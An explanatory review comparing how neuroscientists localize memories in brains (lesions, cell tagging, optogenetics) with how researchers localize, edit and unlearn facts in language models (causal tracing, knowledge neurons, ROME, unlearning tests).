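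Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported a clear human example in 1995. They paired certain colours or sounds with a startlingly loud noise. A patient with damage to both amygdalae could say which ones had come with the noise but developed no bodily reaction to them. A patient with damage to both hippocampi developed the reaction but could not say which ones had come with the noise. A third patient, who had both kinds of damage, neither developed the reaction nor could report the pairing. There was only one patient of each kind, but it is hard to explain this pattern by saying that one test was easier. The pattern shows that the two tests depend on partly different components, but not that either component stores the memory, since damage to retrieval could produce the same results.

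### Many routes to one fact in a model

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" may have learned where the tower stands. Or it may have memorized only that sentence, or give "Paris" because the city often appears in text about famous landmarks. After an attempt to remove the fact, the same test can miss knowledge that remains, because the model may fail on this sentence and still name the city when asked a different question.

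Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, divide test questions into a set Q⁺, whose answers should change, and a set Q⁻, whose answers should stay the same. Let p(x) stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers to question x before the intervention, p′(x) for the probabilities afterwards, and q(x) for the intended ones. A successful intervention then satisfies

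d(p′(x), q(x)) ≤ η for every x in Q⁺

d(p′(x), p(x)) ≤ ε for every x in Q⁻

where d measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and η and ε are the tolerances. To move the tower to Rome, an editor would set q to favour "Rome". For a removal q should be neutral, which is harder to pin down. A model that had never met the Eiffel Tower would probably still favour Paris over Nairobi, so giving every city the same probability would be the wrong goal.

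Luo and colleagues applied one editing method and one unlearning method to 13 models. Editing could alter related facts that should have stayed the same, and unlearning mostly failed to spread to related facts that should have changed. Testing only the target sentence would have missed both problems. Their benchmark uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model with no knowledge will get about a quarter right, and a model that would never produce "Paris" unprompted may still pick it from a list. A set of tests should include open-ended questions as well. Luo and colleagues also asked the models questions of this kind, and from the answers they identified six main ways in which an intervention can go wrong.

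A paraphrase such as "Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" checks whether the answer depends on one wording. A reversed question, such as "Which iron tower is the best-known landmark of Paris?", checks whether the link also works in the other direction. Often it doesn't. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Failure on a reversed question is therefore evidence of removal only if the model answered it correctly before the attempted removal.

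Multi-step questions test whether the model can use the fact. For example, "What is the code of the largest airport serving the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires the model to get from the tower to Paris and from Paris to CDG. The tester also has to ask for the airport code of Paris directly, because a wrong answer may come from the second step. Asking in French is a fairly weak further check, since the tower's name is nearly the same as in English. Japanese is a stronger one, because the prompt shares almost no tokens with the English sentence.

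A model's vocabulary usually allows the same sentence to be split into tokens in more than one way, although software normally uses one standard split. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning techniques on five models and found that 38.6% of alternative splits brought back the old answer. Evaluations that use only the standard split therefore overstate how much a method has removed. The figure counts splits, not facts, so the share of facts with at least one revealing split could be higher. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls how users feed text into them. Baser and colleagues also found that extending an edit to cover more splits made the old answer come back less often but changed neighbouring knowledge more, so testers need to measure both effects.

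### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

All of these tests rely on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that they do not state. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers and defined knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

If the correct answer is Paris, the wrong candidates are Rome, London, Lyon and Berlin, and Paris outscores all of them except Lyon, K is 3/4. The researchers computed K in two ways. For external knowledge, they scored answers using the probabilities the model assigned to each one. For internal knowledge, they applied a simple classifier to the model's activations, trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal K exceeds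 the external K.

Across three models, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms. In some cases the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Asking the same question many times will not expose such knowledge.

A classifier might succeed partly by detecting general signs that an answer is plausible, rather than by finding a stored fact. Ye and colleagues found that an untrained transformer's keys did nearly as well as a trained model's, which shows why such tests need a baseline. The best baseline would be a similar model that never saw the fact in training. If a classifier picks out the correct answer equally well from that model's activations, its success on the first model is not evidence that the first model stored the fact.

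### Facts, skills and text learned by heart

H.M.'s case raises the question of whether language models also have several kinds of memory. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught a model five kinds of material: new words for existing concepts, facts, rules of behaviour, causal rules and procedures. They froze the original weights and trained small additions to the early, middle or late layers, or to all of them. They made up 25 items of each kind and scored acquisition (accuracy on direct and reworded questions), transfer (accuracy on new uses) and boundedness (how often the model correctly did not apply what it had learned).

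New words were easiest to place in the early layers. Training there gave 97.2% acquisition, against 99.7% for training all layers, and boundedness rose from 39.7% to 68.0%, but transfer was 44.3 percentage points lower. For facts, early layers did poorly and late layers did best of the three regions, though training all layers did better still. *LSTMem* also found that writing to later layers gave better recall of new facts. Procedures and causal rules transferred best from the middle layers or from all layers together. Most of the main contrasts also appeared in four other model families.

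The results for words and facts show the crossover that a double dissociation requires. Early layers did better than late ones by 20.9 points at acquiring words, and late layers did better at acquiring facts, so neither region is better at learning in general. But Ramnauth and Scassellati added new material rather than removing old material. As with Hase and colleagues' edits, the best place to add a new fact may not be where the model stores facts from its original training. The finding is a good reason to test facts and skills separately, but only weak evidence that a model stores them in different places.

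Their five kinds do not include verbatim text, which needs its own test. A tester gives the model the opening of a passage and counts how many words of the model's continuation match the original. A model could recite a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower but fail a question about what the paragraph says, or answer the question without being able to recite a line. A publisher who wants a novel removed may care mainly about recitation, whereas a developer removing weapon instructions has to remove the content in any wording. To show that recitation and knowledge of the facts are separate in a model, an experimenter would need one intervention that stops recitation but leaves the facts, and another that removes the facts but leaves recitation.

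### A test table for the Eiffel Tower

The following table covers an attempt to remove only the fact that the tower is in Paris. "Pass" means the model still gives the true answer, so if the removal succeeds, the model should fail in the first two rows and pass in the others.

| Test | Example | Fact removed | One wording blocked | Neighbours lost too | Model damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
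| Paraphrase | The question about climbing the tower, in several wordings, languages and token splits | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Neighbouring fact | The city of the Louvre; the height of the Eiffel Tower | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| General ability | Arithmetic, grammar, reading a short passage | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the model still passes the paraphrase tests, the intervention has changed only its response to one sentence, and the model can still retrieve the fact. If the model has also lost the fact about the Louvre, the intervention was too broad, or the two facts share weights that it changed. Failure in every row is almost no evidence of where the fact was stored, just as a rat's failure to run a maze is no evidence of where it stored its memory of the maze if the rat is too ill to walk. The "fact removed" pattern is the desired result, but a model with hidden knowledge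 could also produce it, so further tests are needed after the removal.

If the model passes the target sentence but fails the paraphrases before any intervention, it has probably learned a string of words rather than a usable fact. In that case, there would be no stored fact about the tower's location to search for.

The tester should first run every question on the unmodified model and drop those it fails. When asking where the Eiffel Tower is, the tester should record the probability the model gives "Paris" as well as its answer. Asking the same question about an invented tower gives a baseline for guessing. If the model gives "Paris" the same probability for both towers, that answer isn't evidence that it remembers where the Eiffel Tower is.

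What counts as a neighbour depends on the purpose. If the aim is to remove everything about the tower, for example, its height moves to the target row. The country is harder to place, because a model that still answers "France" and "in the capital" has in effect kept the city. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to allow those answers.

Even a complete table for one fact supports only a single dissociation. The model may lose the Eiffel Tower fact after a site is silenced because that fact was more fragile than the others, in which case damage almost anywhere might remove it. Testing a second fact helps rule this out. If silencing one site makes the model unable to name the Eiffel Tower's city but still able to name the Colosseum's, and silencing another site does the reverse, fragility cannot explain both results.

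## Finding candidate sites from activity during learning and recall

A researcher has to choose a site before silencing it. Lashley chose by region, which is a crude way to look for a memory that may depend on a few per cent of the cells in a structure. The alternative is to record which parts are active while the system learns or recalls something, and to treat those parts as candidates. This became practical in brains once biologists found genes that neurons switch on when they are strongly active. It is easier in a language model, since a computer can record every activation, but in both cases a part can be active, or even influential, without storing anything.

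### How to tag a cell

Strong activity makes a neuron switch on certain genes, called immediate early genes, within minutes. The most widely used is c-fos. A researcher can stain a slice of brain for the protein that c-fos produces and see which cells were recently active, but only after the animal is dead. Tagging marks the neurons active in a chosen period so that the researcher can see or control them later. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how to tag neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus.

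1. They use mice with an extra piece of DNA, in which the switch that normally controls c-fos controls a protein called tTA. A neuron active enough to switch on c-fos therefore makes tTA as well.
2. They inject a virus that carries another gene into the dentate gyrus. In cells that contain tTA, this gene produces channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens in blue light, together with a fluorescent label.
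3. They feed the mice doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA, so that ordinary life in the cage leaves no tags.
4. They take the drug out of the food for the training session and put it back straight afterwards. Cells active in between become tagged.
5. A day later they shine blue light through an optical fibre, and the tagged cells fire.

The last step is optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off. Shining light on the tagged cells made the mice freeze in a box where they had never been shocked.

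A tag shows that a cell switched on the gene during the window, but not what the cell was responding to. In the dentate gyrus, Ramirez and colleagues found that about 6% of cells were positive for c-fos after a mouse explored a new box, whether or not it also got shocks there, so the number of tagged cells could not distinguish a frightening experience from a harmless one. The window is also wide compared with a conditioning session, which takes minutes. Balmer, Guha and Poll (2025), in *Engrams across diseases*, put the resolution of drug-controlled systems at hours to days. They add that tagging often marks some cells that were not involved and misses others that were.

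Expression of c-fos also doesn't follow activity exactly. *What does engram encode?* (Nambu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which rapid bursts of firing during seizures failed to produce c-Fos protein in several brain areas. In another study, blocking one input to the hippocampus stopped a different immediate early gene, Arc, from responding to experience, although earlier work had shown that cells there still fire when the animal is in particular places without that input. Growth factors can also switch on c-fos. Tagging may therefore miss cells that were active and mark cells in which something other than activity switched on the gene.

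The choice of gene also affects which brain areas show a change after learning. Arai, Osanai and colleagues (2025), in *Combinative Protein Expression of Immediate Early Genes c‐Fos, Arc, and Npas4*, stained the same brain slices for the proteins of three genes, with six mice in each condition. Compared with mice left in their cages, mice that had just gone through fear conditioning had a higher density of c-Fos cells in nine of ten brain areas, of Arc cells in seven, and of Npas4 cells in only three. The overlap between the three kinds of cell increased in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, but less clearly in the dentate gyrus.

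These differences can affect behaviour. Nambu and colleagues describe a 2020 fear-conditioning experiment by Sun and colleagues in which dentate gyrus cells marked by c-Fos made mice more likely to extend their fear to other boxes, while cells marked by Npas4 helped them tell the boxes apart. A researcher who tagged cells with only one of these genes could easily have mistaken part of the memory for the whole.

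### One training session in four parts

Newer tools do not rely on the slow gene. A neuron's calcium level rises when it fires, and these tools tag a cell only if its calcium is high while blue light reaches it. The researcher can therefore choose when cells are tagged by turning the light on and off.

In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a fast version called f-FLiCRE in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. They first checked in cultured neurons that it could distinguish five-second bouts of activity, and found that only neurons stimulated while the light was on gained extra tags.

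Each mouse then spent seven minutes in a box, with foot shocks at two, three, four and five minutes. Pouget and colleagues tagged different groups of mice during different parts of this session. To tag mice while they froze, they used software that tracked ten points on the mouse's body and switched the light on only when most of those points were still.

The next day, Pouget and colleagues put the mice in a neutral box and activated the tagged cells with yellow light, alternating two minutes on and two minutes off. In other mice, the tagged cells carried a protein that silences neurons under yellow light. The team put these mice back in the box where they had been shocked and tested whether silencing the cells reduced their freezing.

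| Period tagged | When the blue light was on | Mice, cells activated | More freezing? | Mice, cells silenced | Less freezing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shocks | The two minutes before the first shock | 12 | No | 12 | No |
| Shocks | 10 seconds during and after each shock | 8 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Freezing | 40 seconds in total, after the third shock | 14 | Yes | 6 | Yes |
| Not freezing | 40 seconds in total, after the second shock | 8 | No | 7 | No |

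Ten mice with no tags also froze as usual under the silencing light. The share of tagged cells was similar in all four activation groups, so a shortage of tagged cells did not cause the failures. The evidence from silencing shock and freezing cells is the weakest, because it comes from only four and six mice, respectively.

The positive results could also arise if shock cells respond to pain and freezing cells to standing still, so that the light simply replays the reaction. Pouget and colleagues tested both possibilities. A mouse that gets its shocks as soon as it enters a box doesn't learn to fear the box, apparently because it has had no time to take in its surroundings. The team gave mice four shocks within the first 20 seconds and tagged the active cells. Ten of these mice did not freeze when they were returned to the box the next day. In six others, activating the tagged cells in the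 neutral box had no effect. Mice that had two minutes to explore before shocks with the same spacing did learn to fear the box, and activating their tagged cells made them freeze.

To control for freezing, Pouget and colleagues moved a dot across a screen above the mouse, which mice treat as a threat from overhead. The mice froze by instinct, but four untagged mice showed no fear of the arena when they returned the next day. In seven others, the researchers tagged the cells active during the sweeps and activated them a day later, and these mice did not freeze. One control included pain and the other freezing, as the simple explanation required, and both lacked only a memory linking the event to the place.

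Activating the cells that had been active before the shocks did not trigger recall, even when the mice had explored for longer before the first shock. Silencing those cells during recall did not impair it. Yet when Pouget and colleagues silenced CA1 as a whole during the two minutes before the first shock, the mice remembered the box poorly the next day. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock changes which CA1 cells represent the box. Whatever the reason, a site can be essential for learning something without becoming the place that stores it.

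Pouget and colleagues used a miniature microscope to record an average of 90 cells per session in nine more mice, and sorted the cells by the same four periods. The four groups hardly overlapped during training, but at recall the next day none was more active than the others, even while the mice were freezing. Only pairs of freezing cells still tended to fire together. Ranking cells by their activity at recall would therefore not have identified the two groups that mattered.

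Tagging at recall also gave a broader set of candidates. Cells tagged during recall later drove freezing, whether the mouse was freezing or moving when they were tagged.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses three runs of the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher records the vector at every token in every layer.
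2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

Let P be the probability of "Paris" in each run. Meng and colleagues define two quantities:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

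indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer and selects the positions with the largest indirect effects as candidates. The following example uses a model with 48 layers and invented probabilities.

| Run | P("Paris") | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Restored at "Tower", layer 15 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
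| Restored at "Tower", layer 40 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Restored at "in", layer 46 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The total effect is 0.70, and restoring the vector at "Tower" in layer 15 recovers 0.45 of it. Restoring the vector at the same token in layer 40 is too late, because attention has already carried the corrupted information to the end of the sentence. The largest effect, from restoring the vector at "in" in layer 46, is the least informative about where the model stores the fact. That vector already contains the answer, so restoring it would recover "Paris" wherever the fact is stored. The effects add up to more than 0.70 because the restored vectors are successive points on the same route, so the effects can't be read as shares of the fact.

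Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The strongest average effect at the last token of the subject was 8.7 points, in layer 15. Restoring only what the feed-forward blocks added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they restored vectors in early layers but kept the later feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state, most of the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward blocks do something important with the subject's name. It doesn't show that their weights contain the city, since a block that only recognised the name and passed it on in a usable form could produce the same pattern.

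Later work has made the method look less precise. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis and found that the pattern was less stable and that many individual facts did not show it at all. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. The peak was in layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". They chose these prompts as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the fact is presumably stored in the same place however the prompt is worded, so at least part of what tracing measures must depend on the wording.

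Tracing feed-forward blocks is also less exact than it sounds, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Each block adds so little that restoring just one has hardly any effect, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains. The paper also offers some support for tracing. In models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, a gradient-based attribution method identified the same site as tracing, and disabling feed-forward blocks confirmed that the early to middle layers mattered most.

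Causal tracing is still used, for example by Han and colleagues in 2026 before they decided which weights to change. It gives reasonable evidence of where a model processes a subject on average, but much weaker evidence of which layer stores a particular fact. Hase and colleagues, whose results did most to show that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, still think it reveals where activations contain factual information.

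### Knowledge neurons

Researchers use gradient attribution to look for smaller units. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applies it to BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. A "neuron" here is a single number inside a feed-forward block that measures how strongly one key responds to the input. Each of BERT's 12 blocks has 3,072 neurons.

Suppose that a neuron has the value w when the model reads "The capital of Ireland is ___", and let P(v) be the probability of "Dublin" when a researcher sets that neuron to v. Dai and colleagues raise the neuron gradually from zero to w and add up the slope of P along the way:

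score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice they approximate the integral with 20 steps. If only this neuron changes, the integral works out exactly:

score = P(w) − P(0)

An exact score therefore equals the drop in probability from setting this one neuron to zero. Attribution done this way is equivalent to ablating a single component, and it has the same weakness when many components each contribute a little.

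Dai and colleagues selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, then kept only those that recurred across most of several wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so it is easy to read too much into that number.

As expected, setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

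Dai and colleagues also picked neurons by how active they were, which is close to what a tag records. Zeroing those neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by only 1.5%, and two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 of them, about half of those picked for each fact. The most active neurons in BERT were therefore mostly ones that are active for nearly every input.

Choosing neurons by their influence on the answer can also pick out neurons that don't store the fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts and kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points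 on average. On his account, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and don't hold the factual information, which reaches the block from attention.

Balogh's result is strong evidence against treating a high score as a sign of storage, but it covers only the last layer of a small model, where the answer is largely settled. He accepts that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers may promote correct answers, and he leaves open whether Dai and colleagues found real storage in BERT. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still uses a later version of this kind of attribution as a baseline for finding knowledge neurons, but argues that features, which are patterns spread across many neurons, are better units for analysis.

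### Choosing the contrast

Neuroscientists worry about missing cells, because a tag can fail, a microscope covers only a small patch, and a busy neuron may never switch on the chosen gene. Researchers who can read a model's activations don't have these problems. For them, the hard part is choosing what to compare, since every search of this kind marks the difference between two conditions. Pouget and colleagues learned more than earlier tagging studies largely because they compared parts of one session instead of whole sessions.

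Causal tracing compares a model that has read "Eiffel Tower" with one that has read noise. Those two runs differ in far more than the city. The first model can also tell that the subject is a landmark, that it is made of iron and that a French word may come next. Other contrasts would narrow this down:

| Change to the prompt | What stays the same | What should stand out |
|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel Tower" becomes noise | The question | Anything that handles the name |
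| "Eiffel Tower" becomes "Colosseum" | The question, and a famous landmark as its subject | What separates Paris from Rome |
| "is in" becomes "is made of" | The subject | What selects the city from other facts about the tower |
| The same question in other words | The fact | What depends on the wording |

The choice of score matters for the same reason. Restoring a component that only indicates that a European capital comes next will raise the probability of both "Paris" and "Rome". *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how much restoring each component recovers the model's preference for the true answer over a chosen false one, such as "Paris" over "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower.

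Even with a good contrast, both model methods use only evidence from recall. Pouget and colleagues could tag cells during learning, and the useful differences appeared at that stage. Nearly all of a model's weights change during learning, so a shortlist has to start from recall evidence, which was less selective in mice.

Unrelated facts can serve as a control, much as the immediate shocks and the moving dot did for the mice. The searcher runs the same procedure on facts about the Eiffel Tower, the boiling point of water and the author of *Hamlet*, and sets aside the components that come up every time. This would have excluded Balogh's eight neurons. Checking only different wordings of one fact would not, because a neuron that responds to almost every prompt will probably respond to all of those wordings too. However, a component that contributes to many facts may still hold part of the target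 fact, so it is safer to keep the rejected components on a second list and return to them if silencing those on the first leaves the fact intact.

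## Switching a site on or writing into it

A sufficiency test activates a candidate site or writes into it. The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield carried out a rough version on people long before anyone could tag a cell. He applied small electric currents to the brains of patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. Ramirez and colleagues recount that 8% of his patients reported vivid memories of random episodes when he stimulated parts of the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus.

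This was weak evidence. Penfield had not witnessed the episodes, so he could not easily tell a memory from vivid imagination, and he could not predict which memory a given spot should bring back. An electric current also excites any cells and passing fibres near the electrode, so the cells that mattered may have been some distance away. A better test needs a memory the experimenter created and a way to activate only the cells involved in it.

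### Light on tagged cells

Tagging made such a test possible. In the 2012 experiment described earlier, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and others tagged dentate gyrus cells in mice while shocking them in one box, box B. Light on the tagged cells later made the mice freeze in a different box, box A, where they had never been shocked. Before the tagging, the mice had frozen very little in box A, with the light on or off.

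Three comparison groups tested other explanations for the freezing.

| Group | Cells that the light activated | Freezing under the light? | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | Cells active during shocks in box B | Yes | |
| No shocks | Cells active in box B without shocks | No | Activating any group of these cells causes freezing |
| Label only | None, because the tag was only a fluorescent label | No | Trained mice fear the light itself |
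| Harmless box | Cells active in a harmless box, before shocks in a different one | No | Activating any tagged cells makes a frightened mouse freeze |

The last group is the most informative because these mice had a fear memory, but the light activated cells linked to a different experience.

Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a 2013 experiment in which Ramirez and others gave mice a false memory. The researchers tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box A, then activated those cells with light while shocking the mice in box B. The mice later froze in box A, where they had never been shocked. They also froze in box B but not in a third box, so they had not become fearful everywhere. Their fear of each box was about half as strong as normal. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that the real box and the artificially recalled one competed as signals for the same shock.

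The method does not work at every site. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) notes that activating tagged cells produced the false memory in the dentate gyrus but not in CA1. Yet Pouget and colleagues later made mice freeze by activating CA1 cells tagged during shocks. The results don't conflict, because the first experiment tested whether activating the cells could create a new association, and the second tested whether it could trigger an old one. Together they show that failing one sufficiency test is poor evidence that a site has no part in memory.

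The outcome also depends on how the experimenter activates the cells. Mark Mayford and colleagues tagged cells across the whole brain while mice explored box A, then activated them with a drug while shocking the mice in box B. The mice later remembered the shock, and froze, only when they were in box B and the drug was again activating the box A cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa think the timing and spread of the activation may explain why Ramirez and others got a different result.

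### What artificial recall proves

Activating a site can trigger a memory stored downstream of it. The dentate gyrus sends signals to other parts of the hippocampus, and through them to the cortex and the amygdala. If the link between the box and the shock were stored in the amygdala, activating the dentate gyrus cells that represent the box could still make the mouse freeze. Stimulation can even produce the right behaviour when there is no memory. Thompson's group made untrained rabbits blink by stimulating the interpositus nucleus.

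Josselyn and Tonegawa argue from another experiment that the light does not merely trigger a reflex. Researchers silenced CA1 during training, which prevented the mice from learning, and light on the tagged dentate gyrus cells then caused no freezing. The freezing in the original experiment therefore depended on something that changed during learning, which rules out an inborn reflex. But the experiment doesn't show where the memory is stored. The change could have been in CA1 or beyond it, and silencing CA1 during training would have had the same effect in either case.

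Engram researchers usually want more evidence than artificial recall. Colón and colleagues also require that inhibiting the cells impair the memory. Josselyn and Tonegawa write that "an engram is not yet a memory", only the physical basis from which one can emerge.

Another weakness is that freezing is poor evidence of what a mouse remembers. The mouse could be recalling the box and the shocks, or it could simply be afraid. The false-memory experiment partly addresses this, because the mice distinguished between boxes. Researchers have also measured other behaviours. In one experiment listed by Colón and colleagues, activating tagged dentate gyrus cells made mice freeze, avoid a place or prefer it, depending on whether the original experience had been bad or good.

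Josselyn and Tonegawa describe an experiment that came about as close as any to writing a memory into a brain without real experience. Researchers stimulated a single olfactory glomerulus in mice, a cluster of connections that responds to particular odours, together with pathways that signal reward or punishment. The mice later approached or avoided the real odour that activates that glomerulus. But the researchers chose only where the signals entered. The lasting change could have formed anywhere the two signals met, so creating a memory need not reveal where the brain stores it.

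Calling a site "sufficient" also assumes that the rest of the system is working. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off as few as five of a language model's attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention block, could lower performance on a particular skill by up to 60%. But the model performed poorly with the heads for a skill left on and most of the others switched off, so those heads were necessary for the skill but not sufficient by themselves.

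### Writing a fact into a layer

Causal tracing is a kind of sufficiency test, since it restores an activation to see whether the answer comes back. Changing the weights seems to test storage more directly. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) partly to run such a test. They reasoned that if feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts, it should be possible to write a new fact into one of them.

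Suppose an editor wants the model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. To do this, the ROME method changes only the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward block.

1. The editor computes a key, k*, to represent the tower. This is the list of numbers that W receives when the model reads "Tower", averaged over short random texts placed before the name.
2. The editor searches for a value, v*, an output of the block that makes the model answer "Rome" while changing its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
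3. The editor changes W so that it turns k* into v* with the least disturbance to its other outputs.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C summarises the keys that the block receives from ordinary text. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, this becomes

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ

For the tower's key, the new matrix gives exactly v*. If another key's overlap with k* is 0.1, its output shifts by a tenth as much, and if it has no overlap, its output doesn't change.

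The formula doesn't depend on where the model stores "Paris". Wk* is what the block produced for the tower before the edit, whether or not that output included anything about Paris. The search for v* accounts for the rest of the model, so it can find a value strong enough to outweigh "Paris" wherever that answer comes from.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After editing through Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons instead, the false answer was more probable in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without an edit. ROME's edits did not carry over to reversed statements, which needed separate edits. The edits worked best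 in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

Later methods can write many more facts. MEMIT, by several of the same researchers, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge undisturbed. Both have trouble when edits are made one at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied 10,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and both methods failed after about 2,000.

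To explain the failures, Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on the size of the edited weights. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number for methods that take them into account. It stays fixed for their own method, which gives the same result at each step as editing all the facts so far in one batch. After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts but to 49.0% of paraphrases. Most of the damage to unrelated answers came in the first 1,000 edits, after which the score for preserving them was 11.3%. After all 10,000, it was 8.8%.

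Liu and colleagues wrote all 10,000 facts into the same five layers of Qwen3-8B, using a choice of layers taken from earlier work. They did not look for each fact before changing it, although these methods are called "locate-then-edit".

### Does the best place to edit match the place of storage?

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged across many facts, tracing effects and editing success both peaked in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact. Edits to GPT-J are usually made in layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing had found where each fact was stored, and editing depended on finding that site, an edit at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

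Hase and colleagues measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

rewrite score = (P′ − P) ÷ (1 − P)

where P is the probability of "Rome" before the edit and P′ the probability afterwards. Tracing effects alone explained only 1.6% of the variation in this score.

One objection is that ROME succeeds so often that little variation is left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of ordinary further training, and set four other tasks:

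- erasing the true answer;
- strengthening it;
- making the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject;
- making it give the true answer despite that noise.

Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. They helped most in the last task, which closely copies the conditions of tracing. Knowing where tracing had found a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to erase it.

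Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that an edit overrides the stored fact. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The earlier example of ten rows that each add one point to "Paris" shows how this could work. If "Rome" starts with 3 points and an edit in another layer adds 8, "Rome" wins by 11 points to 10. The ten rows are unchanged, so undoing the edit would bring "Paris" back.

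Tracing may be a poor way to find the right weights. Guo and colleagues succeeded by editing the layers that look up a fact, which suggests that better localization can help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined whether it helps with removal in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first compared three existing localization methods with a random choice of value vectors, the rows of a feed-forward block's second matrix. In both models they tested, unlearning worked better on the randomly chosen vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the random choice scored 0.529 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, while the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525.

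Lee and colleagues then removed the need for a localization method by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go.

1. They trained a model on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on another 400 questions.
3. They tried to remove the 400 answers by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

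Changing the right vectors gave no clear advantage over changing the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models with two measures, and none of the 16 comparisons was close to statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With one method in Llama, changing the right vectors gave a score of 0.619, and changing the wrong ones gave 0.625.

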